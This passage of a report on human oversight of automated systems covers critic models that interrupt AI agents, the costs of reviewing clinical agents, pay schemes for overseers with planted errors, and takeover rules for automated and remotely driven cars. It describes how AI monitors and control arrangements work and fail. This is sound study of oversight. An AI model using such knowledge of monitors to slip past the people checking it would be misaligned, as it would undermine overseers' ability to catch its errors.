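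Time is the simplest measure of attention, but it's easy to leave out the time a person spends watching the agent. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks with a web-browsing agent. On a set of standard tasks, the person acted for an average of 24 seconds and the agent for 93, so someone who watched throughout would have spent 117 seconds on the task. Interruptions also break up other work. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes counting switches between tasks and measuring how long people take to regain context. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds people's own judgements of how burdensome the interruptions are.

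Two almost equally accurate systems can need very different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that audit patient records, for example to check whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Under its oversight policy, a clinician reviews the answers in which the agent is least confident. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

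These figures depend on how good the reviewers are. Chatrath and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which the arrangement would still meet its target. For example, if an agent handles 70% of cases alone and gets 80% of those right, reviewers must get two-thirds of the remaining cases right to meet a target of 76% overall.

### Stopping instead of taking over

A needless stop usually does less harm than a needless takeover because the overseer doesn't have to do the job. To stop the system, they need only a reason to think something is wrong, and if they find nothing, they can often let it continue. In the invented example of 1,000 decisions, needlessly taking over an ordinary case raises the chance of an error from 2% to 8%. If the overseer instead pauses the case, checks it and lets the system finish, the chance stays at 2% and the only loss is time.

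The advantage disappears when standing still is dangerous, as it is for an aircraft, or when the system can't resume. It also shrinks when many systems stop at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars had to cross junctions with dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat such junctions as four-way stops but occasionally request a confirmation check first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday and made so many requests that a backlog built up. The delayed responses added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of a junction, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

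A car that stops on a quiet street to wait for an answer delays its passenger by a few seconds. An organisation that used such stops to estimate the disruption from an outage would badly underestimate it, because in an outage the same problem stops many cars and each one blocks the others.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Researchers can measure disrupted work more directly with software agents than with people, because the same agent can attempt a task twice, once with interruptions and once without. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did this with no person involved in the interventions. They used a critic, a small language model that watches an agent and predicts whether it will fail.

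They trained the critic on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at two sets of tasks, labelling each step by whether the attempt eventually succeeded. One set, HotPotQA, contains questions that require several facts, and the other, GAIA, contains tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web. On tasks it had not seen, the critic achieved an AUROC of 0.94, the same measure as the AUC in Doku's study. This means the critic would rate a random step from a failed attempt as riskier than one from a successful attempt 94% of the time.

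Vasudev and colleagues then let the critic interrupt agents built on three language models. Whenever the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, it either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. They tested both methods with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones, making four versions. They added a third set of tasks, ALFWorld, in which agents do simulated household chores and usually fail. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

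| Tasks | Agent's model | No critic | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
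| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

With the original probabilities and the undo method, the MiniMax agent's success rate on HotPotQA fell from 64% to 38%. The only clear gain was 2.8 points, for the Qwen agent on ALFWorld.

In all the disrupted attempts, the agent would have succeeded almost immediately. In one, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted before the agent could finish. The agent began a search, the critic interrupted again, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For the MiniMax agent on HotPotQA, the share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to 46%.

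A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can still interrupt far too often, because AUROC measures how well it ranks cases, not whether it acts on the right number of them. In one run through 100 HotPotQA questions, the critic interrupted the Qwen agent at least three times on 78 of them. Without the critic, the agent got only 42 wrong, so the critic must have interrupted at least 36 attempts that would have succeeded. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, since the agent did worse with the critic than without it at every setting from 40% to 90%.

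Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even a perfect critic, one that interrupted only the attempts that were going to fail, would add only 4 to 8 points on HotPotQA. Letting the agent attempt each question twice and always choosing the better attempt would add 7 to 11 points, although that also requires a perfect judge. When a task is easy to repeat and mistakes do no harm, choosing between finished attempts may therefore be better than interrupting attempts in progress.

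Interruptions can also help. In a 15-day randomised trial of the guidance software at Meta, Nanda and colleagues found that engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session and agents processed 5.3% less text. That software diagnosed a specific problem and suggested a fix, whereas the critic's standard warning only asked the agent to reconsider. But more specific advice doesn't reliably help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation tailored to the task, the Qwen agent did better but the MiniMax agent's success fell further, from 37% to 25%.

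### A pilot test

Vasudev and colleagues propose testing an intervention on a small sample before using it widely. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The intervention gains $p\,r$ and loses $(1-p)\,d$, so the change in the success rate is

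$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is positive when $p\,r > d - p\,d$. Moving the terms with $p$ to one side gives $p(r+d) > d$, so the intervention helps only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

The threshold is $d/(r+d)$, where $r$ is the benefit of stepping in when the system would fail and $d$ is the harm of stepping in when it wouldn't. It has the same form as the threshold for acting on an alarm, $C/(B+C)$.

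In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the Qwen agent failed 89% of the time. The critic's interruptions rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes. The threshold is therefore

$$\frac{0.56}{0.12+0.56} \approx 0.82$$

The failure rate of 89% is above the break-even rate of 82%, and the expected gain in success rate is $0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56$, or about 4.5 points. The critic ruined more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, but only 11% of runs would have, so it still did more good than harm. If the agent had failed only 40% of the time, with the same $r$ and $d$, the interruptions would have lowered its success rate by about 29 points.

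In practice, $r$ and $d$ change when the tasks change. The Qwen agent failed 43% of HotPotQA questions, and the pilot's figures would predict a loss of about 27 points, but the actual loss was between 2 and 7 points. Vasudev and colleagues warn against applying pilot results to a different kind of task.

The pilot also predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. In the full test of 202 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 94% of the time without the critic. At that failure rate, the pilot's $r$ and $d$ imply a gain of about 8 points, but the best version gained 2.8. One reason may be that $d$ is hard to estimate when successes are rare. An agent that succeeds on 11% of 50 tasks has only five or six successes for the critic to disrupt. An organisation should repeat the pilot several times and go ahead only if the failure rate is well above the threshold.

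### When a person intervenes

The formula for the change in success also applies to human overseers. With the critic, $r$ and $d$ depend on how well the agent copes with the interruption, because the critic sends the work back to that same agent. A person who takes over does the work themselves, so $r$ and $d$ depend more on that person's skill.

Suppose an overseer redoes each decision from scratch, makes errors 8% of the time, and is no more likely to err where the system has erred. They rescue 92% of the system's failures and ruin 8% of its successes, so they should take over when the system's chance of error is above 8%. This threshold equals the overseer's own error rate, so the pilot test becomes the comparative trigger. If the same cases are hard for both of them, the threshold is higher. An overseer who rescues only half of the system's failures but ruins 8% of its successes should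 wait until the system's chance of error is above about 14%.

People often take over for a few steps and then let the agent continue. In the web-browsing study, Huq and colleagues found that some users nearly always returned control after stepping in, while others tended to finish the task themselves. When control goes back to the agent, the outcome depends on both the overseer's skill and whether the agent can make sense of what the overseer changed.

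A person is harder to test than a critic because someone who has seen a task can't attempt it again as if it were new. This makes $r$ and $d$ difficult to estimate separately. An organisation can still measure the net effect with the random refusals suggested for the calibration test. If people only review finished work, it can also replay old cases under a different rule. Chatrath and colleagues point out that replaying logs doesn't work for takeovers partway through a task, because the takeover changes what follows. Someone has to run or simulate those cases again.

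### How many needless takeovers are too many

In the invented example of 1,000 decisions, a perfect comparative trigger leaves 28.6 errors and a perfect malfunction trigger leaves 39.6. Real overseers will sometimes wrongly believe that they can improve on the system in an ordinary case. Each time they take over one of the 930 ordinary cases, they add 0.06 errors on average, because their error rate is 8% and the system's is 2%. The comparative trigger's lead of 11 errors is gone after

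$$\frac{11}{0.06} \approx 183$$

such takeovers, or about one ordinary case in five.

The limit is lower if the handover itself causes errors. Suppose each takeover adds 2 percentage points to the risk of an error. The comparative trigger's 65 well-chosen takeovers then add 1.3 errors and the malfunction trigger's 20 add 0.4, so the comparative trigger's lead shrinks to 10.1 errors. Each takeover of an ordinary case now adds 0.08 errors, so about 126 such takeovers would eliminate the lead.

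| Ordinary cases taken over | Errors, no handover cost | Errors, 2-point handover cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| 50 | 31.6 | 33.9 |
| 100 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| 150 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| 200 | 40.6 | 45.9 |
| *Malfunction trigger* | *39.6* | *40.0* |

In this example, the overseer can make many needless takeovers before the comparative trigger does more harm than good. At the first break-even point, the overseer has taken over 248 decisions and was right to do so in only 65. The limit is this high because the overseer is only slightly worse than the system at ordinary cases. If the overseer's error rate on those cases were 14% instead of 8%, the limit would fall from 183 needless takeovers to about 92.

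These figures also leave out the overseer's time. Suppose a takeover takes five minutes. With no mistaken takeovers and no handover cost, the comparative trigger needs 45 more takeovers than the malfunction trigger and prevents 11 more errors, or about 20 minutes of extra work per error prevented. If the overseer also takes over 100 ordinary cases, the comparative trigger needs 145 more takeovers and prevents only five more errors, so each error prevented takes nearly two and a half hours. That may be worthwhile in a hospital, but perhaps not in a warehouse. An organisation that values preventing an error at less than two hours of staff time should abandon the comparative trigger well before the overseer takes over 183 ordinary cases.

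### Paying people to watch a reliable system

All these calculations assume that the overseer is paying attention. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating overseers to pay attention becomes more expensive as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that people who oversee a reliable system spend their effort on outputs that are almost always correct. Someone who barely looks therefore gets nearly the same results as someone who checks carefully, so an employer who pays for results gives overseers little reason to check.

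Suppose checking a case takes the overseer $1 worth of effort and catches every error, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct result. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so checking is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least $10. The bonus has to be at least $100 if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and at least $1,000 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The employer would pay that bonus on almost every case, although the overseer almost never changes the outcome.

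Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a general version of this result. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy and workers care only about their average pay, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as $1/p$, where $p$ is the AI's error rate. Even with more elaborate payments based on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as errors become rarer. The model excludes fines and assumes that workers care about the quality of their work only for the money. Many doctors and engineers care about it for other reasons, so the figures above are probably too pessimistic for them, but caring about the work doesn't make it easier to stay attentive through a long run of correct outputs.

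Bastani and Cachon expect some firms to respond by adopting AI more slowly, dropping human oversight and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The last option matches a conclusion from Athey and colleagues' model of authority. An AI with predictable weaknesses is a more attractive option, because people would know which cases to check. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to step in as a valuable skill of its own, and the comparative trigger requires this same skill.

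Yin and colleagues suggest that the employer deliberately plant a wrong AI output in a small share of cases and pay the overseer a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and checking takes $1 worth of effort, a $20 bonus is enough to make checking worthwhile, however rare the AI's own errors are. The bonuses cost at most $1 per case on average. Overseers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. In live work, the employer also has to remove any missed planted errors before they do harm.

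In their model, people never turn a correct output into a wrong one, so there are no needless takeovers. Real overseers who earn money by finding errors may start to see errors that aren't there. An employer who plants errors should therefore also score how overseers handle correct outputs, and withhold part of the bonus from those who keep making them worse.

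## Applying the rules in automated cars

Several kinds of people can take over from an automated car, and they need different rules. A company's test driver watches the road all the time, the owner of a car that drives itself in limited conditions may be reading, and a remote operator may see the street only through the car's cameras.

### Who takes over, and when

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the system does all the driving when conditions allow, but a person must be ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system has to reach a safe state without relying on anyone. The levels describe the role a design gives each person, whether or not they perform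 it, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver.

Test drivers work with cars that may not be ready for the public. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the road and the system, and be able to take over immediately. The manufacturer must train its test drivers to recover from hazardous situations.

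The sensible rule for a test driver is to take over when in doubt. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes cautious disengagements that reduced the risk of a collision during early testing, which suggests that Waymo's drivers followed a similar rule. The formula for acting on an alarm supports this rule, because a missed takeover could kill someone, while a needless one by an alert driver usually loses only some test data. The doubt can be about a fault in the car or about whether the driver has predicted a cyclist's movements better than the car has, so the rule covers both malfunction and comparative performance triggers, with a low threshold for each.

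The owner of a Level 3 car, whom SAE calls the *fallback-ready user*, follows a malfunction trigger. According to FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, the user must be able to drive and be receptive to the system's requests and to "evident" system failures. A system failure is a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving for a sustained period. Standardland's *DDT performance-relevant system failure* adds that the malfunction can be in another part of the vehicle, so a burst tyre could count.

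Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* describes the handover sequence. The system checks for its own failures and for the limits of its intended conditions, and prompts the user to take over in good time. The user then drives on or brings the car to a safe stop. If the user doesn't respond, the SAE standard allows for a cruder measure, such as stopping in the lane. These triggers match the two narrowest definitions of a fault, component failure and operation outside the intended conditions. The word "evident" means that the user doesn't have to look for faults.

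Owners can also switch the system off at any time, so a comparative takeover is possible, but their role does not prepare them for one. Someone who has spent ten minutes reading email has little reason to think she would drive better than a car that has been tracking the traffic. For the same reason, the SAE magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) published an argument that a Level 3 car must handle any urgent situation itself before handing over control, as German law already required.

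California recognizes two kinds of remote helper. A *remote assistant* gives the car information or a new goal when it meets a situation it can't manage, but leaves the driving to the car. A *remote driver* steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Only the remote driver takes over from the car, although the rules require both to be able to bring it to a controlled stop.

| Role | Attention to the road | When they act | Closest rule |
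|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver | Constant | At any doubt about safety | Both triggers, with a low threshold |
| Level 3 owner | None required while the system drives | On a request or an evident failure | Malfunction trigger |
| Remote assistant | When the car needs help | The car can't manage a situation | Malfunction trigger, answered with advice |
| Remote driver | When the car needs help | Someone has to move the car | Malfunction trigger, but a comparative check is also needed |

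### Simulating what the car would have done

When a test driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done, so Waymo simulated the few seconds after each disengagement. Schwall and colleagues applied this method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with test drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. They also included 65,000 miles driven without a driver from January 2019 to September 2020. The software is now seven years old, but the method is still useful for scoring takeovers.

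1. Take the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the disengagement, along with its sensor recordings. Run the driving software from that point to find the path the car would have taken.
2. Check whether this path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. If it doesn't, count no contact.
3. If the paths overlap, replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how people try to avoid collisions. The model brakes or swerves after a realistic response time.
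4. Check again for contact. If there is any, estimate its severity from what the car hit or what hit it, the speed and the angle.

The third step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. Schwall and colleagues imagine a car that slows down for a pedestrian near a crossing. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing, and the recorded path of the vehicle behind goes straight through it. A real driver would probably have slowed down too. (This imagined takeover is also purely comparative, since the car has no fault and the driver simply reads the pedestrian better.)

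Waymo used the software version that was in the car at the time. Running the latest version would have been misleading, because engineers had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve it.

Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. In 27 of the simulated cases, the driver's takeover had prevented any contact. In the other two, the car still collided after the driver took over, but the simulated collision without the takeover was moderately worse. They expected no injury from 16 of the 29 simulated contacts, but five would have been severe enough to set off an airbag.

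By this reckoning, the test drivers were valuable. The cars had 19 actual contacts, including two collisions that the drivers made less severe by taking over, and would have had 46 if the drivers had never intervened. The drivers therefore prevented about one contact every 226,000 miles. A driver could have done little about most of the 19, because another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind in 14 of them.

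More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, but this does not show what share of safety takeovers were needless. Schwall and colleagues counted every time the automated mode was switched off, which would include a driver switching it off to park at the end of a shift. Only a "tiny fraction" of disengagements were for safety. With 29 simulated contacts, a rate below 0.1% implies more than 29,000 disengagements. If 300 of them had been for safety (an invented figure), almost one safety takeover in ten would have prevented or softened a contact. A takeover can also be worthwhile without preventing a contact, for example if it avoids a near miss that would have frightened a cyclist.

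The simulated contacts are a good argument against giving test drivers a narrow malfunction trigger. Nearly all of the 47 contacts involved a mistake or traffic violation by another road user. In four of the simulated contacts, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on when another car tried to pass it on the right. The test driver took over each time, but in the simulation without the takeover, the Waymo car turned and the two cars collided. The software may have been working as designed, so a driver who waited for evidence of a fault might not have taken over before the crash.

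Some of the results depend heavily on assumptions. In one case, a vehicle was driving the wrong way in the Waymo car's lane late at night. Waymo assumed that the other driver was impaired or very tired and would do nothing to avoid a crash, so the simulation ended with that vehicle hitting the stationary Waymo car at 29 mph. With a more alert driver, there might have been no contact. Waymo's models also gave a single response to each situation, although people's reactions vary. Schwall and colleagues mention that a simulation could produce a range of outcomes instead. A company that wants to test its drivers' calibration should prefer a range, because it gives a probability of contact to compare with the driver's own estimate.

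### What California counts

California began requiring companies to report disengagements in 2014. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition of a disengagement. Under that definition, a test driver's disengagement counted if the driver switched off the automated mode because of a detected failure or because safe operation required immediate manual control.

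The DMV replaced this requirement in the rules it announced on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies that test with a driver must now file monthly reports of every time the driver took over in response to a system failure, which the rules define in nearly the same way as the SAE standard. They must report these failures even if their simulations show that no crash would have occurred.

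In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV agreed with companies' comments that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons that don't indicate a failure. It concluded that disengagements were no longer the most meaningful measure of safety. It wanted data on how the system performs rather than on operational decisions or "conservative safety practices".

A count of all safety takeovers makes a company with cautious drivers look worse than one whose drivers wait longer to take over. Even before the change, the California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the disengagement reports weren't designed for comparing companies. Trends in the reports were also hard to interpret. According to DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, an analysis of California's reports for 2014 to 2019 found that disengagements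 started by the system became less common as cars drove more miles, while those started by drivers rose slightly. The rise might mean that drivers trusted the technology less, or that they had learned where its limits were.

The DMV overstates its case by describing the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine ones. The old definition was narrower. Companies may have reported more than they had to, or may have disagreed about what safe operation required. Either problem could have been a reason to clarify the definition instead of abandoning the count.

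The new count leaves out every takeover made without a system failure. If the four drivers in the right-turn cases had been in California under the new rules, and the software had been working as designed, their takeovers would not have counted, although each probably prevented a collision. A company could also report fewer failures just because its drivers step in sooner, since a driver who takes over as soon as a situation looks awkward may do so before any failure occurs.

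What companies report depends on how they interpret "failure". The definition includes performance that is "degraded or inhibited", and the reporting form lists weather, construction and the actions of other road users among the possible causes. One company could reasonably report a car that kept misjudging vehicles on its right, while another could call the same behaviour a design limitation and report nothing.

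The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog argued in 2018 that disengagement reports let the public see the state of the technology, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. The public now learns less about what test drivers do, but the DMV has added requirements for companies to report hard braking during testing and *immobilisations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away.

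An organisation that runs its own tests can count takeovers after a system failure to measure how often the malfunction trigger applies. To learn whether drivers are right to step in at other times, it needs a private log of every takeover made for safety, with the driver's reason and a simulation of what the car would have done.

### Would the driver do better?

The best evidence on whether people drive more safely than an automated car comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table shows Waymo's published crash rates per million miles.

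| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human figure for injuries to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, but it doesn't make this correction for the other two rows. Although Waymo did the analysis, other researchers can check it against the crash reports that all companies must file with the federal government.

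Drivers have weak grounds for thinking they would do better than one of these cars. The average driver has an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, and a Waymo car has one about every 1.5 million. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive person should do better. But even a driver with a third of the average crash rate would have nearly twice as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo. The drivers in the benchmark were also in control from the start, so the comparison doesn't include any risk added by a handover.

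A person should still take over in some situations, such as when the car is heading towards a flooded street that its sensors have mistaken for wet tarmac. An average over millions of miles is little help in judging a case like that. But because of the selection effect, a vague feeling that the car is too close to the kerb isn't a good enough reason to take over.

Performance also varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, they had 88, compared with 169 expected. In the 2019 data, the other vehicle hit the Waymo car in almost all such collisions, and a person at the wheel would have faced the same risk from the driver behind. The smaller improvement therefore doesn't show that a person should take over in queues of traffic.

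The figures apply only to Waymo's cars on the city streets where they operate, so they aren't evidence about another company's robotaxi. They are even less relevant to a Level 2 car, which relies on the driver to catch its mistakes.

### How long a takeover takes

The owner of a Level 3 car might be a good driver and still take over badly because the car gives too little warning. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, discussed in Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), found that takeover time depends strongly on circumstances such as how much time the driver has, what else they were doing, how urgent the situation is, and whether the car's request is a sound, a light or a vibration.

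Wang and Zhou also cite Eriksson and Stanton (2017), who found that people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. Most took over near the short end of that range, but some took much longer. At 30 metres per second, or about 67 mph, a car covers 57 metres in 1.9 seconds and 771 metres in 25.7. If a designer bases the warning time on the average driver, slower drivers will not have enough time. But these drivers had no reason to hurry, so the longest times probably exaggerate how slow people would be in an emergency.

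Some failures happen too fast for a warning to help. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly, the software had misread a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location and shut the driving system down. The car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. A person ready in the driver's seat might have prevented the crash, but someone reading a message probably wouldn't have. A malfunction trigger can't help much with a failure this fast. The remedy is a car that can stop itself safely when its main system shuts down.

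Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily take over well. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a review of studies of what happens after a takeover, found that drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner. But Jia, Huang and Du (2024) found that greater awareness didn't always shorten the full takeover time, especially in complex situations. Agrawal and Peeta (2021) found that awareness before a takeover had no significant effect on collision risk or on how smoothly people drove afterwards, whereas mental stress made both worse.

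A camera that checks where the driver is looking can't establish on its own that she is ready to take over, because she can have her eyes on the road and still be too overloaded to do so. The review concludes that mental load and spare mental capacity matter more than awareness alone, and both are harder to observe.

An organisation estimating the harm from a handover should consider what the car does after the driver reacts, such as braking too hard, drifting out of the lane or getting too close to another vehicle. Reaction time is easy to record, but it doesn't measure these effects. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, could relate warning time to takeover quality only in qualitative terms, which suggests that no single warning time would suit every rule.

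### When drivers step in without a request

Most of these experiments took place in simulators, where the car asks the driver to take over. In a Level 2 car, drivers often decide for themselves when to take over. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers in 99 car models. They excluded takeovers before a turn, a lane change or a stop at a red light, because in those the driver only wanted to do something the system couldn't. That left 6,206 takeovers while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

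In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the system disengaged. Measuring takeovers from the system's log will therefore often put their start too late, after the driver has decided to take control.

Wang and Zhou then looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They measured *time to collision*, which is the distance to that vehicle divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement and then rose.

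The figures don't show that these takeovers were harmful. People tend to step in when a gap is already shrinking, and it keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. The system might have let it shrink further. Finding out would require simulating the system's response, as Waymo did. The 1.2-second figure is still useful to designers because it shows that the danger often peaks after the person takes control. Automatic emergency braking should stay active during that period, so that switching off the driving system doesn't also remove the driver's protection.

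The same study comes close to testing whether drivers follow the comparative trigger. Wang and Zhou modelled how drivers brake just after taking over, using 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle. The model's predictions of the distance to that vehicle were typically off by 1.34 metres over five seconds. Wang and Zhou then applied the model to the period before the takeover to predict how a human driver would have handled the next second. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the model predicted a human driver would.

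Drivers seem to step in when the car brakes later or more gently than they would. They are comparing its driving style with their own, rather than its results. A car can safely brake later than a person if it reacts faster, and a driver who takes over for that reason gains nothing. A Level 2 driver is still right to be cautious, since she is responsible for the car and can't tell whether it is braking late or hasn't detected the obstacle. Carmakers could reduce needless takeovers by making the car brake more like a person, or by showing the driver that it has detected the vehicle ahead.

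The sample may not represent ordinary drivers. The recordings came from cars fitted with openpilot, an add-on driving system that can also record a factory system, and volunteers contributed many of the drives. People who install it probably know more than most drivers about what their cars can do.

### Remote drivers who hit things

Tesla has reported three cases in which a robotaxi needed help and the remote operator who took over crashed it. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes the crashes, based on Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

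| Date | Why the car needed help | What the remote operator hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The system wouldn't move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | The car had stopped on a dead-end street in Houston | A hidden tree stump, after entering a grassy slope | 2 mph |

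The Houston crash caused no injuries and only minor damage. It was the first that Tesla formally classified as having a remote operator in control.

Three of the 22 crashes that Tesla had reported involved remote operators, but that doesn't show how risky remote driving is. Electrek points out that Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators step in, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. Three crashes would be alarming in 50 interventions but might be acceptable in 50,000. Crash reports also leave out every case in which an operator freed a car without hitting anything.

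The crashes show that a malfunction trigger for remote drivers lacks a comparison between driving the car remotely and leaving it where it is until someone can reach it. In each case the system couldn't continue, so someone did have to help, as the trigger indicated. But the car was stationary, so the alternative to remote driving was to wait, not to let the system drive. Waiting does little harm on a quiet dead-end street. If the car is blocking an ambulance, accepting some risk of a low-speed bump may be better.

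Handovers are also unusually difficult for remote drivers. They join partway through a situation that the software has already failed to handle, and Electrek notes that they have a delayed connection, a limited view and no physical feel for the car. In Houston, a person standing beside the car might have noticed the stump.

Waymo avoids most of this by having its remote staff advise the car instead of driving it. It told a US senator in February 2026 that it had never used remote driving and that the car can reject their advice. It has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph with the steering fixed, but said it had used the tool only in training. The Houston car was also travelling at 2 mph when it collided, so a low speed limit reduces the damage but doesn't prevent a collision. Relying on advice also has drawbacks, such as the backlog of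 requests during the San Francisco power cut.

A reasonable rule for a remote operator is to try advice first, and to drive the car only if leaving it stopped would be worse. If the operator can't see the ground the car is about to cross, they should send someone to it unless the stopped car is creating a danger.

California's new reports could eventually provide some of the missing numbers. For each immobilisation, a company must record how long the car stood in the lane before a person drove it away, on the spot or remotely. Combined with crash reports, these records could show how often remote driving ends in a collision and how long cars wait when nobody drives them remotely.

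## Applying the rules in clinical decision support

Clinical software usually only advises, so nothing happens to the patient until a clinician acts, whereas an automated car keeps driving unless someone takes over. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) note in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that the AI tools American regulators have approved for clinical decisions typically play a supporting role. Because the clinician already holds the authority, taking control means overriding a recommendation.

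The usual rule is comparative. A doctor can reject the software's advice if she thinks her own decision would be better, even when the software is not malfunctioning.

Malfunctions still occur, and clinicians can act on them without comparing their own judgement with the system's. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to check a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital. The reminder also appeared by mistake when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. A clinician who recognises that fault can dismiss the reminder and report the problem.

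### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz tested how well professional radiologists use AI advice on 324 chest X-ray cases from Stanford's hospital system. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding. Its only input was the image, whereas radiologists normally also have the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

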